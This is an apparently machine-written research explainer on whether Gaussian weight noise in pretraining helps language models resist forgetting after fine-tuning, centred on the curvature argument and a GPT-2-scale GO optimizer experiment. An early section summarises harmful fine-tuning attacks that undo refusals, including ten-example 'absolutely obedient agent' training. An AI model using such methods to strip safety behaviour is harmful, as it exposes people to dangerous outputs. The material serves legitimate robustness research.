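# Does Gaussian noise injected during pretraining make language models robust after fine-tuning?

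## What is pretraining noise, and what would count as robustness after fine-tuning?

Pretraining noise is random disturbance that developers add to a language model during the first and longest phase of its training. They can add it to the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, so that the model has to predict text well even when those numbers are slightly off. Later training, called fine-tuning, changes the same weights. The question is whether a model pretrained with noise keeps more of its earlier abilities after fine-tuning, and whether its safety training is harder to undo.

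### From pretraining to harmful fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. During pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets a little better at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The standard measure of error, or loss, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Pretraining a leading system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is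 a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular way of responding to requests.

Fine-tuning continues the training on much less data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants, and the loss is again the NLL, computed on the wanted output. If θ stands for all the weights of the pretrained model, the goal of SFT is to find a change Δθ that makes the wanted outputs likely under the new weights θ + Δθ. The argument for pretraining noise is based on the expression θ + Δθ.

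Safety training is fine-tuning too. A base model may continue a request for help with a crime much as it continues any other text, so developers train it to refuse. They use SFT on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not. The refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, and anyone who can train the model further can change those weights. Many people can, because some developers publish their weights and others sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads data and the company runs the training. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data that removes a model's safety behaviour or teaches it harmful skills, whether or not this is intended.

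### How little data it takes

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine-tuning damaged the safety of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every response for harm from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored a 5.

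The most direct attack trained each model for five epochs (passes through the data) on ten harmful requests with compliant answers. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, and to 80.3% with fifty examples. The ten examples fit in a single batch, so the ten-example attack on Llama updated the weights five times. Ten examples with no overtly harmful content were about as effective. They trained the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and to open every answer by agreeing, and after ten epochs GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate had risen from 0% to 87.3%.

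Fine-tuning for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. (GPT-3.5 Turbo starts at 5.5% here and 1.8% above because the two tests used different system prompts.) Some later work misattributes the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures to Llama-2, including *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

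In fine-tuning on Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally reduced safety more, and Qi and colleagues suspect that larger and less stable updates are the reason. That would be consistent with safety getting worse the farther the weights move. But five updates on harmful examples reduced Llama-2's safety about three times as much as a full pass through Alpaca, so the content of the data must also matter a great deal.

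Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight more recent chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The type of data made a large difference. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to write a plan when asked for help with robbing a bank, but it still refused after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, weakened refusal more than LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The results are worse when the attacker is deliberate. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues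 (2026), in *TamperBench*, attacked 21 models with public weights and could make every one of them harmful while keeping most of its ability.

### What Gaussian noise is, and where it can enter

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Its mean is zero, so the numbers are positive as often as negative, and its standard deviation σ sets their size. About two thirds of them fall between −σ and σ, and about 95% fall between −2σ and 2σ. A noisy copy of a model with weights θ has weights θ + ε, where ε holds one independent random number for each weight. The typical length of ε is σ times the square root of the number of weights, so small changes to many weights add up. Noise with σ = 0.01 on 100 million weights moves the model a distance of about 100 in weight space, in a random direction.

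With weight noise, the training program draws a new ε at each step. It computes the loss and its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) at θ + ε, applies the resulting update to the clean weights θ, and discards ε. With learning rate η, plain gradient descent becomes θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε). Chen and colleagues pretrained a small model this way and then fine-tuned it, so theirs is the most direct experiment on the question.

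In *Gaussian Weight Sampling for Scalable, Efficient and Stable Pseudo-Quantization Training*, Ahn and Yoo (2025) added rounded Gaussian noise to model weights during pretraining so that the weights could be stored in fewer bits. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with up to a billion weights on up to 300 billion tokens. Rounding turns roughly 72% of the noise values into exact zeros, and the size of the noise varies with the largest weight in each block of the network. Training speed fell by as little as 1.4%, and the models performed as well as or slightly better than models pretrained without noise.

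Developers can also add noise to a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes two methods: adding Gaussian noise to the outputs of each layer's components, and dropout, which sets a random share of the entries to zero and scales up the rest. The paper applies these methods to models that are already trained, but a developer could also use them during training. Unlike weight noise, activation noise depends on the text being processed, and it changes intermediate results while leaving the weights as they are.

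In *NEFTune*, Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) added noise to input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, while fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca. This raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, from 29.79% to 64.69%. This large gain concerns how well a model learns from fine-tuning and is not evidence about what noise in pretraining would preserve.

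Gradient noise and weight noise both act on the training step, but with gradient noise the program computes the gradient at the clean weights and adds the noise afterwards: θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + ε). The noise stays in the weights, and the program never measures the loss at a disturbed point. Google's Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, pretrained a model with a billion weights this way. They limited each training example's influence on the gradient and then added calibrated Gaussian noise, to guarantee that no single passage of training text leaves much trace in the model. This protection reduced the model's accuracy. It correctly answered 51.8% of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, against 71.3% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size.

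Some papers use similar terms but don't study Gaussian noise injected during pretraining. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) studies random junk in the training text and finds that it has little effect on the pretraining loss. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, use Gaussian noise as a target. After a model has had safety training, their method pushes its activations on harmful text towards that noise, so that an attacker can recover less from them.

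Weight noise is the main case because fine-tuning also changes the weights. Pretraining with weight noise trains the model to work at θ + ε, and fine-tuning then moves it to θ + Δθ. The hope is that noise leads pretraining to flat minima, where the loss rises only slowly when the weights change, so that the model's tolerance of ε extends to Δθ. The obvious worry is that ε is random, whereas Δθ depends on the fine-tuning data.

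### Four outcomes under one word

A claim that noise makes a model "robust" can mean four different things, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

The most basic kind of robustness is keeping pretrained abilities. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model to hold conversations wants it to predict general text or solve mathematics problems as well as before. Losing such abilities is called forgetting, and researchers usually measure it as a rise in NLL on pretraining text or a fall in benchmark scores. A fair test also has to check what the model learned from fine-tuning, because a model that hardly changes will forget very little but be of no use to the developer.

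Retaining safety behaviour under ordinary fine-tuning may be a different kind of robustness. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why fine-tuning on Alpaca weakens refusals: forgetting, and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models forget which requests are harmful. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each original chat model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with at least 97.7% accuracy in all 138 models, including some that complied with most of the harmful ones. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the models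 that still refused.

So the models still detected the harm but answered anyway. A pretraining method could fully preserve knowledge and still leave refusals as fragile as before. It could also happen to protect whatever links knowledge to refusal, but measuring NLL on pretraining text would not reveal that.

In Rosati and colleagues' definition of resistance to harmful fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model to minimise the loss on a harmful dataset and succeeds once a harm score g passes a threshold φ that the defender has chosen. Resistance is the smallest number of training steps the attacker needs to succeed, and a defence works if the attacker lacks the time or computation to run that many. Rosati and colleagues distinguish resistance from stability, which means that the defended model is still as good at harmless tasks, and from trainability, which means that honest users can still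 fine-tune it about as easily as before.

If robustness means resistance to harmful fine-tuning, retaining abilities can count against the defender. Hossain and colleagues call an attack successful only if the model becomes more compliant with harmful requests and keeps most of its general capability, since a compliant model that can do very little is not much of a threat. By that measure, a model that forgets less during fine-tuning would give the attacker a better result. Choices made in pretraining can affect resistance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a case in which developers filtered text about biological hazards out of the pretraining data, and the model became over ten times more resistant to learning those skills by fine-tuning than models with defences added after pretraining. But filtering works by withholding knowledge from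 the model, which weight noise does not do.

The remaining sense of robustness is tolerance of other disturbances, which is what Ahn and Yoo had in mind. The main example is quantization, which rounds each weight to a nearby value so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Rounding errors resemble random noise much more closely than the changes made by fine-tuning do, because they are small, spread over the whole network, and serve no training objective. Weight noise can probably produce this kind of robustness more easily than the other three.

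A model can be robust in one way but not in another. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, keeps refusing harmful requests when moderate random noise disturbs its weights. They also found that ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples destroy its refusals but leave its mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.

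## Why might training with noise help a model survive later weight changes?

The case for weight noise rests on two approximations. The first is that noise raises the training loss by an amount that depends on the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends upwards) averaged over all directions. The second is that a later weight change raises the same loss by an amount that depends on the curvature in the direction fine-tuning moves the weights.

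### What noise adds to the loss

Each training step uses a single random draw ε, but over many steps the draws average out. In effect, the training program minimises the smoothed loss

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ε)],

which is the average of the ordinary loss L over all Gaussian noise of size σ. Chen and colleagues minimise it with what they call the Gaussian-augmented (GO) optimizer. It draws separate noise for every text in a batch and leaves the update itself to a standard optimizer such as Adam.

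A Taylor expansion shows what the averaging does. For small ε,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½·εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. If the curvature in some direction is 10, a step of length s in that direction from the bottom of a valley raises the loss by ½·10·s².

Now average over the noise. The term gᵀε vanishes, because the noise has a mean of zero. In εᵀHε, the product of two different entries also averages to zero, because the entries are independent, while the square of each entry averages to σ². Only the diagonal of H remains:

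L_σ(θ) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2)·Tr(H).

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which equals the sum of the curvatures along any full set of perpendicular directions. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature. The cubic term of the expansion also averages to zero, so the next correction is of order σ⁴.

With σ = 0.01, the value Chen and colleagues used in pretraining, σ²/2 is 0.00005, so a trace of 1,000 adds 0.05 to the loss. The optimizer can lower the total by fitting the text better or by moving to weights with a smaller trace. The second is possible only if different sets of weights fit the text about equally well but differ in curvature. Large neural networks probably have many such sets. In linear regression, the curvature depends only on the data, so weight noise just adds a constant to the loss.

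The derivation holds only if the noise has a mean of zero. Xia, Pang and Deng (2025) faced this constraint in *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated*, where they prepared image-recognition networks for quantization. They wanted to inject noise that resembled real rounding errors, but those errors do not average to zero, so injecting them directly would make training minimise a shifted version of the loss. They instead subtracted the previous step's draw from the current one so that the means cancel.

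Christopher Bishop proved in 1995 that training on slightly noisy inputs is equivalent to Tikhonov regularization, which penalizes the derivatives of the network's output so that the output changes smoothly with the input. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization* that one term of this penalty contains a curvature that can be negative, so training may reward what the penalty should limit. Weight noise has a similar problem. Away from a true minimum, some curvatures are negative, and their sum, the trace, can be small because large positive and negative values cancel. Chen and colleagues accept that pretrained language models probably have some directions of negative curvature.

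Also in the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber connected flat minima with better performance on new data. More recently, *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) used a filter from signal processing to blur the loss, which fills in narrow dips and leaves broad valleys. The method follows the gradient of the blurred loss, which it estimates by random sampling. This earlier work was mostly about generalization, which is accuracy on new data while the weights stay the same. Good generalization is only weak evidence that a model will keep its old abilities after its weights change.

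### Forgetting depends on the direction of the change

Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights from θ to θ + Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the same expansion to the pretraining loss. Long pretraining leaves the gradient small, so they drop that term, which gives

forgetting ≈ ½·ΔᵀHΔ = ½·‖Δ‖²·κ.

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights have moved and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. In this approximation, curvature in other directions does not matter. The formula covers only how well the model predicts pretraining text, and a loss that measures refusals may have different curvature.

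The fine-tuning data determine Δ, so its direction isn't random. If it were, the expected value of κ would be the average curvature, which is what weight noise reduces. A two-weight example shows how much the direction of Δ can matter. Models A and B are each at a minimum of the pretraining loss and fit the pretraining text equally well.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature in the first direction | 100 | 10 |
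| Curvature in the second direction | 1 | 10 |
| Trace | 101 | 20 |
| Loss added by noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| Forgetting after a step of 0.1 in the first direction | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Forgetting after a step of 0.1 in the second direction | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Training with noise favours B, whose trace is five times smaller. B forgets a tenth as much as A if fine-tuning moves the weights in the first direction, but ten times as much if it moves them in the second. A forgets less only when the step lies within about 18 degrees of the second direction, so B is the better choice when we know nothing about the later fine-tuning. But a real model has millions of directions, and noise could greatly reduce its trace by flattening directions in which fine-tuning hardly moves the weights, which would do little to reduce forgetting.

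A developer who knew the direction of the later weight change in advance could add noise only in that direction. If it were the second direction, training would favour A, because the noise would penalise only the second curvature. Xia and colleagues do something similar for quantization. They can simulate the rounding during training, measure the errors in each part of the network, and shape the noise to match.

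Fine-tuning is much harder to anticipate. As Watts and colleagues note, whoever pretrains a model usually does not know what others will fine-tune it for. Even if they know the task, they may not know in which direction fine-tuning will move the final pretrained weights. Noise of equal size in every direction is a reasonable hedge, but it is not tailored to the change that fine-tuning will make.

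Some evidence suggests that general flattening also lowers curvature in the directions that fine-tuning moves the weights. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on program code and measured the curvature along the change each run made. It was lower in models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) than in models pretrained the usual way. Each model's fine-tuning took its own path, so the measurement depends on both the pretrained model and its fine-tuning. SAM also chooses its disturbances differently from weight noise, so the result applies to noise training only to the extent that the two methods are similar.

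### Average-case noise and worst-case SAM

SAM aims to minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Searching the whole neighbourhood at every step would be far too slow, so SAM computes the gradient g and takes a trial step of length ρ uphill, to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖. It then computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Computing two gradients per step takes roughly twice as much compute as ordinary training. Weight noise needs only one gradient per step, because its disturbance is chosen at random.

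Near a minimum, the worst disturbance of length ρ adds about (ρ²/2)·λ to the loss, where λ is the largest curvature in any direction. Training against the worst case therefore reduces the largest curvature, while training with noise reduces the sum of all the curvatures (the trace). Models A and B don't show the difference, because B is better on both measures, but a model C with curvatures 12 and 1 does. Training with noise favours C over B because its trace is 13 rather than 20, whereas training against the worst case favours B because its largest curvature is 10 rather than 12.

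Whether random noise or worst-case perturbations prepare a model better depends on the fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning behaves more like a random disturbance than a worst-case one, and they designed their optimizer on that basis. They also find that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights in nearly worst-case directions, so there is less reason to expect random noise to help safety training survive it.

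Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, derived what SAM's shortcut minimises when ρ and the learning rate are small, assuming that the minima form a connected surface along which training can drift. They first considered a program that faithfully minimised the loss after an uphill step of length ρ. Among the minima, it would minimise the *smallest* nonzero curvature. It would therefore favour A, where that curvature is 1, over B, where it is 10, even though A has by far the sharpest direction.

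SAM avoids this because it makes a second approximation. Its update ignores how the uphill direction changes with the weights. Wen and colleagues proved that under this update, if every step uses the full dataset, the gradient gradually lines up with the direction of largest curvature. The uphill step is then the worst-case step, so SAM reduces the largest curvature as intended, even though each approximation alone is misleading.

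With one training example per step, SAM instead reduces the trace of the Hessian, which weight noise also reduces. In the simplest case, each example's loss curves in only one direction, so its largest curvature equals its total curvature. Averaging this over the examples gives the trace of the whole Hessian.

Real training uses batches larger than one example but smaller than the whole dataset, and at these sizes the gradient is not guaranteed to line up. Chen and colleagues describe SAM as falling between the worst-case and average-case aims because its uphill step is approximate. On Wen and colleagues' analysis, batch size matters at least as much. Watts and colleagues used batches of 256 in their small models and expected SAM to reduce the trace approximately, which is reasonable, but the theorems don't prove it. If they are right, results with SAM are indirect evidence about weight noise.

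### Larger weights can make the noise harmless

The most serious objection to noise of fixed size is that its effect depends on the scale of the weights. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the function unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss with respect to each layer's weights. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Laurent Dinh and colleagues, who showed that such rescaling can make a network that generalizes well look arbitrarily sharp.

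With weight noise the worry is that a network may look flatter than it is. Language models contain normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If every weight feeding into such a layer becomes c times larger, the layer cancels the change and the output stays the same. For those weights L(cθ) = L(θ), and differentiating twice gives

H(cθ) = H(θ)/c².

Making the weights ten times larger therefore reduces the noise penalty a hundredfold without changing the function. If model A could be rescaled this way, its curvatures would fall from 100 and 1 to 1 and 0.01, and it would look much flatter than B while giving the same answers as before. Training with noise of fixed size favors larger weights as well as genuine flattening. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, counteracts this growth but does not rule it out.

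This growth may still be useful, because some later changes also have a fixed absolute size. Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Each weight therefore moves by very roughly the learning rate per step, regardless of the weight's size. If a fine-tuning run moves the original model A by 0.1 in the first direction, a similar run might also move the enlarged version by about 0.1, and the forgetting would then fall from 0.5 to 0.005.

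However, the enlarged model has changed ten times less in proportion to its weights, so it has probably also learned less of the new task. A developer can compensate by raising the learning rate tenfold. The weights then move by 1, and forgetting returns to ½·1·1² = 0.5. Larger weights therefore protect a model when the fine-tuning settings are fixed, but not when an honest developer or an attacker adjusts them until the model has learned what they want. Watts and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing forgetting between models that have learned the new task equally well.

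Larger weights give no protection against quantization. In the common scheme that Xia and colleagues use, the gap between neighbouring rounded values is proportional to the range from the smallest weight to the largest, so if all the weights grow tenfold, the rounding errors do too.

For these reasons, some studies scale the noise to the weights. To test a finished model's tolerance of noise, Watts and colleagues move each layer's weights in a random direction by a fixed fraction of their norm, between 0.9% and 2.5%. Scaling up a whole layer therefore doesn't make it more tolerant of the noise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight, which also cancels the effect of rescaling between units inside a layer.

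The same paper compares this relative noise with noise of fixed size on small language models from the Pythia family, at many points in training. It measures each model's tolerance, the amount of noise needed to raise its loss by a set amount. With relative noise, tolerance mostly fell as the models became more complex by a theoretical measure, as predicted. With fixed noise, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights changed size during training. Chen and colleagues both trained and tested their models with fixed noise, so some of the tolerance they measured could come from larger weights.

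### Where the second-order approximation fails

The two formulas, (σ²/2)·Tr(H) for noise and ½·ΔᵀHΔ for forgetting, hold only while the loss is approximately quadratic. Measurements by Chen and colleagues show roughly where this approximation fails for random noise. They added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of a 127-million-parameter model that had been pretrained without noise. The loss rose by 0.02 at σ = 0.005 and by 0.08 at σ = 0.01. This fourfold increase from doubling σ matches the formula and implies that Tr(H) is about 1,600. The formula then predicts rises of 0.32 at σ = 0.02 and 0.72 at σ = 0.03, but the actual rises were 0.63 and 3.03. Beyond σ = 0.01, the loss therefore rises much faster than its curvature at the original weights would suggest.

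For fine-tuning, by contrast, the quadratic prediction usually overestimates forgetting, as Watts and colleagues found when they compared it with measured forgetting after fine-tuning on program code. The prediction was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates but became less accurate as the learning rate increased. It was also less accurate for models that had been pretrained longer, and more accurate for models pretrained with SAM than for the others.

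One likely reason is that the loss cannot keep rising quadratically for long. The models choose among about 100,000 tokens, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of only 11.5. Whatever the reason, the formula gives a rough upper limit on forgetting. Flattening the loss in the direction of fine-tuning lowers that limit, which makes less forgetting likely but does not determine the amount.

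Training with noise does not itself rely on the approximation, because the program computes the real loss at θ + ε. But the noise is spread over millions of directions, and with σ = 0.01 it typically moves the weights only 0.01 along any one of them.

The total weight change from fine-tuning lies along one direction. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Alpaca, one run moved the weights a distance of 3.14, which is hundreds of times farther than noise of that size would move them along the same line. Training with noise can flatten the loss near the start of this path, but we would have to assume that the rest is flat too. Randomized smoothing provably limits how fast a noise-averaged score can fall along the path, but that limit is useful only over much shorter distances.

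Benchmark scores fit the quadratic approximation even less well than the loss does, because each answer counts as either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues perturbed Qwen2.5-7B's weights in a random direction and found that its mathematics score stayed at 0.84 until the noise reached σ = 0.0015. Its coding score fell slowly at first, from 0.88 to 0.80 at σ = 0.003, then dropped to 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. Within the level region, which they call a basin, the model often words its answers differently but still gets them right. The curvature at the centre of a perfectly level basin is zero however far away the edge is, so a developer has to find the edge by experiment to know how much fine-tuning a skill can survive.

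## What happened when a model was pretrained with weight noise and then fine-tuned?

A small language model pretrained with weight noise forgot about a quarter less during fine-tuning than a matching model pretrained without it. It was slightly worse at predicting text before fine-tuning and clearly better afterwards. The evidence is a single comparison between two models. Chen, Dong and colleagues first reported it in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025), an early version of the paper on basins that they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

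### How the GO optimizer works

The GO optimizer changes the point at which the training program computes the gradient and leaves the rest of training alone. For a batch of B texts, one step goes as follows:

1. Draw a separate noise vector εᵢ for each text, with one Gaussian number of standard deviation σ for every weight.
2. Run the model on text i with the weights θ + εᵢ and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss, still at θ + εᵢ.
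4. Average the B gradients and pass the result to an ordinary optimizer, which updates the clean weights θ.

The ordinary optimizer here is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. It is the standard choice for pretraining language models. The finished model's weights have no added noise, and it runs like any other model.

A loss with two weights shows how this procedure finds flatter regions. Let L(a, b) = ½·b·a², with b above zero. Every point with a = 0 is a minimum, and these points form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is b, so the valley gets wider as b gets smaller. Without noise, training stops at the first point it reaches on the floor, because the gradient there is zero.

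With noise, the program computes the gradient at a = ε, slightly to one side of the valley floor. The slope in the b direction there is ½·ε², which is positive whether ε is positive or negative, so every step lowers b slightly. The slope in the a direction is positive as often as negative, so its effect averages out. The weights therefore drift along the floor towards the wide end of the valley, even though the clean loss is zero everywhere on the floor.

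In a real network, the same effect pushes the weights towards a smaller trace. At σ = 0.01 this push is weak and probably needs a long training run to make much difference.

Drawing separate noise for each text makes the training steps more accurate than sharing one draw across the batch. The gradient at θ + ε is roughly g + Hε, where g is the gradient at θ and H is the Hessian. The Hε term averages to zero over many steps but adds error to each one. Averaging over B independent draws divides the variance of this error by B, while a single shared draw does not reduce it.

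Drawing separate noise for each text also adds work. A batch of 100 texts and a model with 127 million weights require 12.7 billion random numbers per step. Drawing and adding them takes little computation compared with the rest of training, which uses roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or about 6,000 per weight for a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest that GPT-2 can process. The larger inconvenience is that the texts in a batch can no longer share one copy of the weights, which may slow training on real hardware. GO still computes only one gradient per text, as AdamW does, while SAM computes two.

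### The experiment

Chen and colleagues pretrained two models with the GPT-2 architecture, one using AdamW and the other using GO with σ = 0.01. Each had 127 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and trained for 300,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The remaining settings came from a public code repository. If the batches had the usual size for reproducing GPT-2, about half a million tokens, each model processed around 150 billion tokens. That is more than 1,000 tokens per weight, which is very long training for a model this size by current standards.

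Noise with σ = 0.01 is substantial for a model of this size. GPT-2's weights usually start training with a standard deviation of 0.02, so at first the noise is half as large as the weights.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca with an ordinary optimizer and no noise, and measured how well they still predicted web text. Leaving out the noise was the right choice for this question, because any difference in forgetting must then come from the pretrained weights.

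### Forgetting fell by about a quarter

| | AdamW | GO |
|---|---|---|
| NLL on pretraining text, before fine-tuning | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| NLL on pretraining text, after fine-tuning | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Rise in NLL | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| LAMBADA perplexity, before fine-tuning | 38.3 | 40.8 |
| LAMBADA perplexity, after fine-tuning | 94.1 | 80.1 |

The GO model's loss was 0.03 higher than the AdamW model's before fine-tuning but 0.12 lower afterward, because it rose 27% less. The GO model still forgot a great deal, as the probability it typically gave the correct next token fell from about 5.1% (an NLL of 2.97) to 3.4%. For the AdamW model, this probability fell from 5.3% to 3.1%.

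LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, which people can usually guess only if they have read the whole passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL, so lower is better. Fine-tuning multiplied the AdamW model's perplexity by 2.5 and the GO model's by 2.0. The NLL therefore rose by 0.90 for the AdamW model and 0.67 for the GO model, which is 25% less for the GO model.

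The similarity between the two reductions is reassuring because LAMBADA's passages differ from the web pages in OpenWebText. But both results come from the same two models, so we can't tell from LAMBADA whether another pair would behave the same way.

A rise in NLL may also overstate how much knowledge a model has lost. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's short, tidy answers shifts the model's predictions toward that style, so it predicts news articles and forum posts less well even if it has lost no knowledge. Some of the 0.55 rise could come from this change of style. Briefly training the model on web text again would help separate the two effects, because a change of style should reverse much faster than a loss of knowledge.

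### Why the multiple-choice tests show no benefit

The GO model matched or did worse than the AdamW model on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and on ARC, a set of school science questions. If noise protected abilities in general, we would expect the GO model to do better. However, models of this size have so little of these abilities that the tests can hardly detect forgetting.

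The published results for *gpt2-124m-fineweb*, a similar model trained on one rented graphics card for about $6, show this clearly. They include scores for OpenAI's original small GPT-2 and for the new model before and after supervised fine-tuning on instructions.

| | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 10,042 | 2,376 | 1,172 |
| Expected score from guessing | 25% | about 25% | about 25% |
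| Original GPT-2, 124 million weights | 29.6% | 43.8% | 22.4% |
| Similar model before SFT | 29.7% | 45.4% | 25.3% |
| Similar model after SFT | 30.3% | 48.2% | 25.3% |

These models score at or barely above chance on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, so their scores have almost no room to fall. ARC-Easy scores have more room to fall, but the score rose after SFT. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuning data were probably different from Alpaca, but it gives little reason to expect these tests to show forgetting in a model this small.

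Each benchmark has a limited number of questions, so chance can also produce small differences in score. If we treat two models' scores as independent samples, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of at least about 1.3 percentage points on HellaSwag, 2.8 on ARC-Easy and 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Both models answer the same questions, so a paired comparison could detect somewhat smaller gaps. Small differences on ARC in either direction are therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

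The experiment supports the claim that noise in pretraining preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary prose. Testing whether it would also preserve skills such as arithmetic or programming would require a model that has those skills.

### The GO model still learned the new task

Chen and colleagues also found that the GO model learned Alpaca at nearly the same rate as the other model. If noise had protected the GO model only by making its weights larger, it should have learned much more slowly.

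But the two models' weights may have moved different distances, since the shared fine-tuning procedure didn't force them to move equally far. In the quadratic approximation, forgetting grows with the square of that distance. If the two models had the same curvature along their fine-tuning paths, the GO model would forget 27% less by moving about 15% less far, since 0.85² is about 0.72. A difference of that size might be hard to see in a learning curve, especially late in fine-tuning, when further movement usually brings only small gains.

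If two models learn the new task equally well, it may not matter to a developer whether one forgets less because its weights moved a shorter distance or because it tolerates a longer move. The difference matters for the theory, because a shorter move would reduce forgetting even if the noise had not flattened the loss. Testing the practical claim requires comparing models at equal performance on Alpaca, as Watts and colleagues do. Testing the explanation also requires measuring how far each model's weights moved and the curvature along the way.

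### The cost in pretraining loss

Noise makes the training problem harder, and the GO model had a higher NLL than the AdamW model throughout pretraining. In a shorter comparison, AdamW reached an NLL of 3.05 after 40,000 steps and GO reached 3.11. At 300,000 steps the gap was 0.03, half as large as in the shorter comparison.

Late in pretraining, even a gap as small as 0.03 takes a lot of computation to close. AdamW's loss fell by only 0.11 between 40,000 and 300,000 steps. If we assume that it fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, AdamW would have passed a loss of 2.97 after about 170,000 steps. GO needed 300,000 steps to reach the same loss, so on this crude estimate the noise wasted roughly 40% of the training.

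AdamW produced the better model for use without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, however, the GO model predicted web text better than the AdamW model, and its lead was four times as large as its deficit before fine-tuning. The result after fine-tuning is more relevant because most models that the public uses have been fine-tuned, but a gentler fine-tuning run would cause less forgetting, so the noise would help less.

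The shrinking gap is encouraging for GO, but two points are weak evidence of a trend. Longer training may let GO find weights that fit the text as well as AdamW's and are also flatter. But the gap could also shrink because both loss curves level off, even if GO always needs the same multiple of AdamW's steps to reach a given loss.

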